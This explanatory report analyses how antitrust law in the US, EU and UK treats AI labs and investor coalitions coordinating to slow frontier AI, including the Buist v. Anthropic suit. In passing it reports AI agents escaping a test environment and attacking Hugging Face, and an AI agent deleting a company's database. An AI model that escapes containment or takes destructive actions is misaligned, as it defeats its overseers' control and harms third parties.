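The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in April 2000, were the main American guidance on cooperation between rivals for 24 years. They explained how the agencies weighed the benefits of joint research, production, purchasing and marketing against the harm, and they described "safety zones". According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. A second zone covered joint research if at least three independent rivals were capable of similar work.

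The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They said the document did not reflect court decisions since 2000 or newer business methods such as algorithmic pricing. Ferguson, who was not yet the FTC's chairman, dissented. He later said the decision "left millions of businesses in the dark".

On 23 February 2026 the agencies under President Trump opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. They asked for comments by 24 April and listed joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and information sharing among the possible subjects, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Lawyers also expected them to consider sustainability alliances. In July the agencies were still revising the guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Antitrust specialists were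 still asking for guidance on AI safety in November. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes it as an account of how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls.

Restoring the old text would do little for the frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly exceed 20% of any market for the most capable models, and they would also exceed the 25% threshold for joint research that the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, proposed to the agencies, according to AI Central. The old research zone might have helped, since Meta, SpaceX and a Chinese developer could count as three independent rivals. But the safety zones never covered agreements that are unlawful per se, so labs that agreed to train fewer models would probably have fallen outside them whatever their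 market share.

The old guidelines fit investor coalitions even less well, because the agencies wrote them for companies that cooperate in making or selling something. Investors who write to AI labs sell no models, so on one view their share of the AI market is zero. On another view, a plaintiff would attribute to them the market share of every lab in which they own stock, as Texas did with investors in coal companies. New guidelines would help investors only if they settled which view is right.

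The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a better model for labs. In it, they said that companies sharing technical information about attacks, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software, are unlikely to break antitrust law, because companies do not normally compete on such details and a rival cannot use them to work out future prices. By the same reasoning, labs could share flaws in their models, attempts at misuse and reports of accidents. The statement does not help them agree on release dates or the pace of development, as the Mondaq commentary on safety points out.

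### Letters for a particular plan

A group can ask the Justice Department for a business review of something it plans to do, but not of something it is already doing. The group describes the plan and hands over the relevant documents. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might, or that it declines to take a position, and it later publishes the request and the reply. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions on questions that are new or important to the public.

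A favourable letter covers only the facts that the group described, and the department can change its mind. It does not bind states or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find it persuasive. Preparing a request can take months of legal work, and the department can take months to reply.

The Justice Department can move faster in an emergency. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic it promised to answer requests about the disease within seven days, and in April 2020 it cleared a joint effort by five medical suppliers to find and distribute protective equipment. The suppliers were working with the federal government to deliver more masks and gowns. A request to release fewer AI models would be much harder to approve because it would reduce supply.

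Stanley Woodward, the official running the Antitrust Division, has said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The Justice Department has reportedly considered updating its guidance for AI safety work.

### How past exemptions fared

Congress has exempted particular industries many times, and some exemptions long outlasted the reasons for them. In 1945 it left most insurance business to the states, partly so that insurers could pool data on losses, and it removed that protection from health insurers only in 2021. In 1970 it allowed competing newspapers to merge their business operations and set advertising prices together if one of them was failing. Most of those arrangements have since ended, usually because one of the papers closed.

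Regulated industries can also use their protection to keep rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which could exempt agreements between airlines from antitrust law, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column. Congress abolished the board in the 1980s.

Narrower laws have caused fewer complaints. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, but it exempts nobody from antitrust law. If the members notify the agencies, a plaintiff who wins can recover its actual loss, plus interest and costs, but not the usual triple damages. Labs could use this law to test each other's models or pay for a shared safety laboratory, but not to agree on a pause, because the Act's definition of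 a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' own separate research. Holland & Knight also regards the Act's protection as only partial.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help each other respond, but not when they fix prices or divide markets. The analysis on Lawfare suggests copying this exemption for AI safety, or amending existing laws to create safe harbours for safety work. An AI version could cover information about dangerous capabilities, attempted misuse and testing methods. But companies could not be sure that the protection would last. Congress let the 2015 Act lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before passing a short extension.

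Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest existing equivalent to a waiver. It lets the president's officials sponsor "voluntary agreements" among companies for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that officials could not achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. Government representatives attend the meetings and keep records, and companies that stay within the agreement have a defence even against private antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for medical supplies.

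Officials could try the same route for AI without a new statute. They would have to decide that slower development serves national defence, and a lab that disagreed could refuse to join. The officials now in charge show little interest in this.

### The case against special treatment

Ferguson, giving his personal opinion at Georgetown University, said that companies which ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off all his "alarm bells". He argued that regulation would raise the cost of entering the market, and the exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the labs of trying to form a cartel, according to Townhall. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

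These critics have interests too, and Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. Their theory also requires both parts of what Ferguson described. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to slow down and nobody else had to, Cohere and Meta would gain time to catch up. Outsiders usually benefit when their competitors form a cartel. They lose only if the leaders also obtain rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this argument about regulation. That argument is a good reason for Congress to consider any exemption separately from new safety rules.

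Progressives are equally doubtful. Lina Khan said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the labs' request "a ruse" in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that "legitimate collaboration" on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

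Kanter's answer is right about joint testing, but it doesn't specify which collaborations are legitimate. The labs' lawyers want to know whether an agreement to delay a model would count as legitimate.

The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia also told the agencies that they oppose special rules for particular industries and prefer to judge each case on its facts, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They accepted that restrictions can be lawful if a genuine joint project reasonably needs them. Two labs that test each other's models could probably agree not to publish each other's secrets. An agreement to stop training is harder to defend this way, because stopping would be the project's main purpose rather than a restriction the project needs.

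In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists about joint AI slowdowns. Most of those who answered rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That flexibility helps enforcers but may not suit a company that has spent money relying on the guidance. At least one specialist was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

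The answers are anonymous and the Chamber chose the panel, so they don't measure professional opinion as a whole. But they match what Khan, Kanter and Woodward said independently, and few specialists in this debate seem to want Congress to legalise a joint slowdown. Guidance would probably be enough for testing and for sharing reports of accidents. If the labs do need to slow down together, guidance would not be enough. A law that required every lab to slow down would then be better than one that let them agree among themselves, because labs that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other. Amodei moved towards legislation in November, when he proposed principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

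### Europe's test for sustainability agreements

European authorities have given more guidance than American ones on agreements that serve a public purpose. In 2023 the European Commission rewrote its Horizontal Guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, and added a chapter on sustainability. The Commission's definition of sustainability includes human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as climate change. It does not mention catastrophic AI risk, but the list is open-ended, so labs could argue that it covers preventing an attack on a power grid.

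Agreements that don't affect competition, such as one to share a database of suppliers that use sustainable methods, raise no problem under the guidelines. Shared standards get a soft safe harbour if every interested competitor can take part in setting them, nobody has to adopt them, and members remain free to exceed them. Members must also avoid exchanging sensitive information unnecessarily and give outsiders access to the result. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members must together have no more than 20% of the market. Large labs that agreed on a common safety test could use the price and quality alternative, which the American safety zone did not offer.

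An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Those conditions could be tested, for example, if several labs agreed to hold back a class of model for six months.

They would first have to show a benefit that is objective, concrete and verifiable. A general claim that the world would be safer is too vague, so they would need evidence that the delay reduces an identifiable danger, for instance by giving engineers time to fix a known weakness.

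The restriction must also be indispensable, meaning that the labs could not reasonably get the same benefit with less harm to competition. Labs could argue that a lab that delays alone loses customers to the others, an obstacle the Commission recognises in the guidelines. But the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An agreement to do what the law requires is usually not indispensable, unless it achieves the goal faster or more cheaply.

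Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. If an agreement adds €3 to the price of a product, its buyers must on average get at least €3 worth of benefit. The Commission lets companies count benefits to society if the people who buy the product largely overlap with those who benefit. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so that benefit counts. European shoppers who pay more for cotton grown with less water elsewhere do not benefit from the water saved, so that benefit does not count. A catastrophe would harm AI users along with everyone else, so preventing one resembles the fuel example. The labs would probably find it harder to prove that the benefit exists than to show that their users share in it.

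The last condition is that some competition must survive, even if the agreement covers a whole industry. Labs that delayed one class of model but still competed on price and on their other products might meet it.

The Commission did not write the chapter with shareholders in mind, and none of its examples concerns investors who press companies they hold shares in. Ordinary competition rules still apply to these investors, because asset managers compete with each other. A European coalition also has to consider the separate takeover rules on investors who act in concert.

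### Britain's narrower and friendlier guidance

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. It covers only environmental agreements, not those with other social aims such as better working conditions, so an agreement on AI safety falls outside it. The CMA is most lenient on climate change agreements, where companies can count the benefit to all UK consumers, even if most of them never buy the product. The same reasoning would also apply to other dangers that threaten everyone, but the CMA did not extend it to them.

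The British guidance is more useful than the EU's on shareholders. The CMA accepts that shareholders of a single business can normally act together to support its environmental policies, for example by voting the same way. A coalition that asks three competing AI labs for the same thing goes beyond that example because it deals with several rivals and its subject is not environmental. It could still argue by analogy if it approached each lab separately about that lab's own testing.

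Both authorities also give informal advice on particular plans. The best-known British letters went to the Fairtrade Foundation and the environmental charity WWF-UK, and in 2025 the Commission advised a port operator that wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment. None of this advice went to an investor group. The WWF letter is the closest comparison because it concerned supermarkets that planned to ask their suppliers to set targets for cutting emissions. The supermarkets compete with each other, as asset managers do, and would be making the same request of suppliers that also compete. The CMA said it did not expect to take action against the plan.

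Advice from British or EU regulators would not protect a coalition in the United States. American antitrust law covers foreign agreements that have a direct and substantial effect on American markets, so a French asset manager that joined a pact to restrict OpenAI's output could face a suit in Texas.

### Would an exemption for labs help investors?

A congressional exemption for labs that agree to slow down would reduce one legal risk for investors. If an investor coalition passes assurances between labs that then slow down together, a plaintiff can describe the coalition as the hub of an unlawful agreement. If the labs' agreement were lawful, that claim would mostly disappear, and investors could urge each lab to join an officially approved slowdown without helping anyone break the law.

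A law exempting agreements between labs would not protect an agreement between investors. If OpenAI and Google signed an approved pact, Meta refused, and a group of lenders then agreed to give Meta no money until it signed, Meta could sue the lenders for a boycott. Congress often keeps boycotts illegal even for the industries it protects. Insurers, for example, are still liable for them under the 1945 law. Section 7 would also remain a risk unless Congress covered it too, since it concerns how investors use their shares.

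Investors could even endanger the labs' protection by taking part. Courts read exemptions narrowly, and a group can lose its exemption by including outsiders. Congress exempted farmers' cooperatives in 1922, but in 1967 the Supreme Court held that the citrus cooperative Sunkist did not qualify because about 15% of its members were packing houses that grew no fruit. The labs' lawyers would have good reason to keep shareholders out of the labs' discussions.

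Whether an exemption covered investors would depend on its wording. One modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law could cover any private company that shares safety information, including an asset manager. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lists "financing" among the interests that officials may consult when they set up a voluntary agreement, so investors could in principle join one. The waiver Amodei described was for conversations among labs.

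Existing law already gives investors strong protection when they lobby together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws against their competitors, the truckers, because people may join together to petition the government. Pension funds and asset managers can therefore jointly ask Congress to require safety tests, or even to limit the training of new models. The protection covers only genuine lobbying, so a coalition would lose it if its members used the campaign as cover for a private deal with the labs.

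Investors need guidance that specifically addresses joint action by investors. It would be most useful if it covered whether members of a coalition may tell each other how they plan to vote, whether they may send the same request to several labs, and which topics are safe to raise. The antitrust agencies began to address these questions in their 2025 brief in the Texas case, where they accepted joint work on corporate governance in general terms. A coalition could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan, such as a common request that each lab publish its own test results.

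The request would itself be risky. The coalition would have to describe its methods in full to a department that has sided with Texas on the main points of law, and the department would eventually publish that description. Even a favourable reply would not bind the states that sued BlackRock.

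## Whether preventing catastrophe can justify a joint demand to slow down

Investors who jointly ask AI labs to slow down, mainly for safety reasons, will have to defend the request under existing law unless officials grant an exemption. The enforcers in the Texas coal case think a good reason cannot make an agreement to restrict output lawful. Defenders of investor coalitions reply that owners are allowed to reduce a danger that threatens everything they own. The labs are already in court over a similar question, but no investor is a party to the case.

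### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs, who are in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They ask for triple damages and an injunction.

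The subscribers accept that any lab may slow down on its own for safety, but they object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Almost all the subscribers' evidence is public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. About an hour later Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, shared it with the comment "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed with it that day. The subscribers treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, making a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they cite no internal documents, confidential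 witnesses or minutes, and do not claim that the safety worries are fake. Their theory resembles the federal agencies' reading of the old Texas cinemas case, in which accepting an invitation to act together is enough.

According to Stan, the subscribers are using Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence against him. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google. The subscribers argue that the companies asked whether the conduct was lawful because they knew it was coordination, and that going ahead without an answer proves intent.

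Other readings fit these statements at least as well. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Outside audits could provide that confidence without a deal with a rival. Musk used his three words to praise an essay, without promising anything. Nobody named a speed, a cap on computing power or a date. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The plaintiffs' best such fact is Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies had been talking for weeks. But he said they talked about safety, and he named only Anthropic and Google, so the case against Musk's company is the weakest.

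The subscribers also trace the coordination to July, when employees of several labs signed the statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is poor evidence of a deal between companies, because the signatories were asking the government for help. The subscribers do not object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

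The harm these plaintiffs claim is also unusual, because cartel victims normally complain that they paid too much, while these plaintiffs say they will pay the same price for a worse model. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and competition would have produced a model worth $32 a month to its user by next spring. If the slowed model is worth $28, the user loses $4 a month. Ten million users would lose $240 million over six months, and triple damages would come to $720 million. To prove the $4 loss, though, economists would have to estimate the quality of a model that nobody built.

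The subscribers also sued six days after the alleged agreement, before they could have lost much. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so their claim for one is stronger than their claim for damages.

The labs had reasons of their own to slow down. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight. That pause came before Amodei's essay, and the escape is enough to explain it without a pact. Anthropic was still developing more advanced systems in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A jury would have to separate any effect of the alleged agreement from what each lab did for its own reasons.

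So far the reported disputes have been about where the case should be heard. SpaceXAI asked the judge to split off the claims against it and send them to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. No reported ruling has dealt with whether the companies agreed to anything or whether anyone suffered harm.

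In a separate case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. A California federal judge let the users avoid arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The alleged wrong was different from the one in *Buist*, so the dismissal is weak evidence about that case.

The labs now also face the opposite accusation. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, arguing that the companies endanger public health and so break California's unfair competition law. If the nonprofits won, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because each lab would be following a court order rather than an agreement with its rivals.

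The FTC is also investigating the labs, over possible violations of consumer protection law and apparently not over coordination. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks later. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts this with the agency's 2024 inquiry into cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, which was about competition. The FTC has said little, and it could widen the inquiry. So far, only private plaintiffs have publicly challenged the alleged slowdown.

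### Why slower progress can count as less output

A pact to slow down can hurt customers as a cartel does, even if no lab raises its price and each can sell as many subscriptions as before, because customers pay for what a product does. If two laptop makers agree to keep using last year's processor at the same price, buyers get less for their money, much as if the price had gone up. In an example from The Indian Express, each of four carmakers may decide to add a safety feature before it launches its next model, but the four may not agree that none of them will build a faster car for several years.

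Enforcers have challenged agreements of this kind before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the theory. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

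Both pacts kept a product dirtier, whereas the labs say that theirs would make a product safer. Their lawyers would certainly stress that difference, but it may not protect the labs. In both cases, enforcers objected that rivals had stopped competing to develop something, and labs that agreed to slow down AI capabilities would be doing the same.

How harshly a court treats a joint slowdown would depend on its terms. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. According to Legal 500, another firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for defending a pact to slow innovation, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what the law forbids. The labs could answer that no court has considered a pact on training AI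 models, and that courts should not condemn a new kind of restraint without examining it. That argument worked for the asset managers in the coal case, but it is weaker for the labs, since they compete directly with each other and only their product is new.

### Good motives in court

Competitors have often told courts that their agreements protected the public. The Supreme Court addressed this defense most fully in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design unsafe buildings and bridges.

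The Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that courts applying the rule of reason look at how an agreement affects competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition is good. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would come close to repealing the Sherman Act. The subscribers in *Buist* reason the same way when they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

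The engineers' argument resembles the case for slowing AI, which is a problem for the labs. The engineers said that price competition would make bridges fall down, and Amodei says that competition on speed will let models escape control. The labs could point out that the engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, and every client, expert or not, while a limit on models that can break into power grids would cover far less. The Court also said that some ethical rules can promote competition, but it did not say that a narrower agreement not to compete would be lawful if it were safer.

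The Supreme Court also ruled against a group whose cause had more public sympathy. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. The city gave in within about two weeks, and many people in its government agreed that higher pay would attract better lawyers. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Court nevertheless held that the strike was unlawful per se, because competitors had withheld their services to raise their price. Investors who jointly withheld capital from a lab would be suppliers acting similarly, although they would be demanding a change in the lab's conduct instead of more money.

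In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA, which runs American college sport, asked for lenient antitrust treatment because it pursued educational aims as well as money. The Supreme Court unanimously refused and told it to take that argument to Congress. The Court upheld an order that stopped the NCAA from limiting education-related benefits such as laptops and postgraduate scholarships.

*Alston* also shows how a social aim can help a defendant in an antitrust case. The trial judge found some evidence that fans like college sport partly because the players are not professionals, and she left in place the limits on pay unrelated to education. Amateurism therefore helped the association only to the extent that it made college sport more appealing to customers.

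Under these rulings, courts need not decide whether a defendant is sincere. The French AI company Mistral accuses some established labs of using the moment to consolidate their position, and an executive at Proton, a Swiss software company, calls their proposal "totally self-serving", according to The Indian Express. A judge who follows the engineers' case can ignore both these accusations and the labs' denials.

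### Safety as part of the product

Under *Alston*, labs and their investors do best to describe safety as something customers are buying, which is often true. Tom's Hardware mentions an AI agent that ran into a problem and deleted a company's database. A firm choosing an agent would pay more for one that had passed a serious test of such behaviour. If several labs publish their results on the same test, customers can compare them, and the labs have a new reason to compete on safety.

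This argument is weakest for the catastrophic risks that concern investors. A bank that buys a model to write software gains little from the model's refusal to help a stranger make a virus, because most of the benefit goes to people who are not parties to the sale. A lab can argue that any reputable customer wants a supplier that does not endanger the public, and some would pay for it, but that amount is probably small compared with the value of a faster or more capable model.

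Amodei's checkpoints fall between a quality standard and a pause. If one lab passes the alignment tests in a week and another in six months, each still sets its own pace, and a lab can get ahead by being better at safety. But if all the labs agree to wait until the slowest has passed, or choose a test that no lab can pass, they have agreed on a pause.

Courts have tolerated private safety standards under certain conditions, which they developed mostly in cases where they condemned abuses. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a ceramic gas burner for heating houses could not get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It alleged that the association's tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced the results, and that utilities belonging to the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Such a refusal would do more harm than a bad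 review, because the burner was worthless without gas. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a safety standard. A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many states and cities copied into law. A company proposed that the code allow plastic pipe for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. A jury awarded the plastic-pipe company $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. But the Court said that safety standards can greatly benefit competition when experts set them on the merits, through procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result.

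A federal appeals court took a similar view in the same year. The American Petroleum Institute had delayed certifying a new kind of sucker rod, which drives the pump in an oil well, and the manufacturer sued. The court ruled for the institute because the institute had only given an opinion and oil companies remained free to buy the rods. That court covers Texas, so its ruling binds the judge in the coal case.

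According to Legal 500, Vinson & Elkins draws much the same line for AI and considers it lawful to test safety jointly and share information about threats.

An investor coalition can stay fairly close to the sucker-rod case by asking each lab to take a test written by an independent body, such as METR, a research organisation that Amodei suggested as an outside evaluator, and to publish the score. The antitrust risk grows if Amazon or Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic and develop competing models, help write the test while belonging to the coalition. It grows much more if the members agree not to lend to a lab that fails, because a lab that cannot raise money is in nearly the same position as a burner that cannot get gas.

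### Boycotts for a political end

People who boycott a business for political reasons have stronger legal protection than competitors who do it for money. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants, with demands that included desegregated schools and Black police officers. The merchants won $1.25 million in state court. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that the First Amendment protects a peaceful boycott that seeks political and economic change.

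Two years earlier, in *Missouri v. NOW*, a federal appeals court had considered a boycott under the Sherman Act itself. The National Organization for Women persuaded other groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri's hotels and restaurants lost business, and the state sued. The court held that the Act did not cover a boycott whose aim was to change the law.

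The protection for political boycotts has limits. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. They gained nothing from it, but in 1982 the Supreme Court unanimously held that they had broken labour law. The Washington lawyers also relied on *Claiborne Hardware*, but the Court rejected the comparison because the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves, whereas the lawyers were trying to raise their own pay.

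A church that sells its shares in every lab until Congress passes a safety law, and invites other churches to do the same, resembles the women's organisation. A group of banks that refuses to refinance one lab until it delays a model is closer to the lawyers. Pension funds and asset managers fall between the two. To satisfy their duties to clients, they normally say that they act for financial reasons, but in a boycott case this weakens their position because it is evidence that they expected to gain.

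Recent disputes over advertising show how enforcers treat joint refusals based on values. In 2025 the FTC allowed Omnicom, an advertising group, to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion on condition that the merged company not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual clients may still tell Omnicom where to run their own advertisements. The order became final that September, but it is a settlement, so no court decided whether such agreements are illegal.

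A similar rule for investors would let each client tell its manager to avoid a lab, but would forbid managers from agreeing on a common list of labs to avoid. Asset managers could accept this, although it would rule out a coalition's most forceful option.

A federal judge has been more sceptical of boycott claims than the FTC has been. In August 2024 X, Musk's social network, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies. It claimed that they had used a joint programme on "brand safety", meaning keeping advertisements away from offensive content, to withhold billions of dollars from it. The federation shut the programme within days. In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle, in Dallas, dismissed the suit and did not let X file it again, because X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law exists to prevent. A company's loss of customers is not in itself harm to competition.

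The ruling would help investors who refused to finance a lab, but less than it helped the advertisers. A chocolate maker gains nothing if X shrinks and another social network can then charge more. A fund that refuses to finance Anthropic while holding shares in Alphabet and Microsoft might gain from the refusal, and Anthropic's customers could argue that it left them with fewer models to choose from.

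### Asking the government instead

Labs and investors face the least antitrust risk when they ask the government to slow AI down. The Supreme Court protected the railways' joint campaign against truckers in 1961, and in 1965 it extended the principle in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. The miners' union and the large coal companies had allegedly lobbied the Labor Department for a higher minimum wage at mines that supplied a federal power agency, knowing that small mines could not afford it. The Court held that such lobbying did not break the Sherman Act, even if its purpose was to eliminate competitors. The rule, called Noerr-Pennington after the two cases, also covers lawsuits, so investors could probably file a joint brief supporting the nonprofits that want a California court to halt new models.

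The protection depends on who imposes the restraint. The railways wanted a law, and any harm to truckers would have come from the legislature. The Washington lawyers also wanted the city to change its rates, but they went on strike to get the change, and the strike was itself the restraint. Similarly, labs may ask Congress to cap the size of training runs, but they may not agree to a cap among themselves to show Congress that it works. The steel-pipe companies lost this defence because they lobbied a private association, even though governments routinely adopted its code.

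The rule also does not protect sham petitioning. In 1972 the Court let a case go ahead against trucking companies accused of opposing rivals' licence applications regardless of merit, simply to block the rivals' access to regulators. This exception poses little risk to a coalition that genuinely wants a law.

Protected lobbying can still be used as evidence against defendants. In *Pennington* the Court allowed a trial judge to admit it if it helps explain the purpose of the defendants' other conduct. The subscribers in *Buist* are using the July statement and Amodei's plea for a waiver in roughly this way. If investors wrote to Congress that the labs must slow down together and also met the labs privately, a plaintiff would try to show the letter to a jury.

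Encouragement from officials does not give companies the antitrust immunity that a law could. On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation with the main AI companies. The subscribers had already sued several of those companies for agreeing on voluntary standards, and the government offered the companies no immunity, as Legal 500 points out. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to hold prices up argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them.

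The government may refuse a petition. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware, and his administration dismissed the labs' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Koenig. The public is more receptive. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast.

### Would a catastrophe destroy the market itself?

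Antitrust courts accept only benefits to competition as a justification, so defenders of a slowdown could try to argue that preventing a catastrophe is such a benefit. Markets need customers, electricity and working computers. If a model might destroy these, a pact that stops it protects the conditions companies need to compete. A judge could then weigh the pact under the rule of reason without putting a value on human life or deciding that competition is bad.

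There is some precedent for allowing agreements that a market cannot exist without. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that sports teams have to agree on schedules and rules, because otherwise there would be no games to sell. A pause in AI training fits this precedent badly because it creates nothing for customers to buy.

In 1933, at the depth of the Depression, the Supreme Court let 137 Appalachian coal producers sell their coal through one agency. The producers had argued that collapsing prices were destroying the industry. Seven years later, the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* also claimed to be saving their market from ruinous competition, but the Court held that such claims were no defence to price fixing. Courts have seldom relied on the coal decision since. A failed power grid would be far worse than low prices, but investors who jointly demanded a slowdown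 to prevent one would still be asking a court to accept that competition has become too dangerous, as the engineers did.

Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to weigh the benefits of a pause against its costs. Suppose that a six-month pause costs customers $10 billion in slower improvements, and that a catastrophe would cost the economy $5 trillion. The pause is worth $50 billion if it makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, but only $5 billion, less than it costs, if it lowers the probability by a tenth of a point. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to tell these cases apart. Amodei told CBS News that the chance of something bad is "very low" if companies build AI in the right way and "very high" if they do it wrongly. He knows the technology, but a jury could not calculate the value of a pause from his warning, and his company is a defendant.

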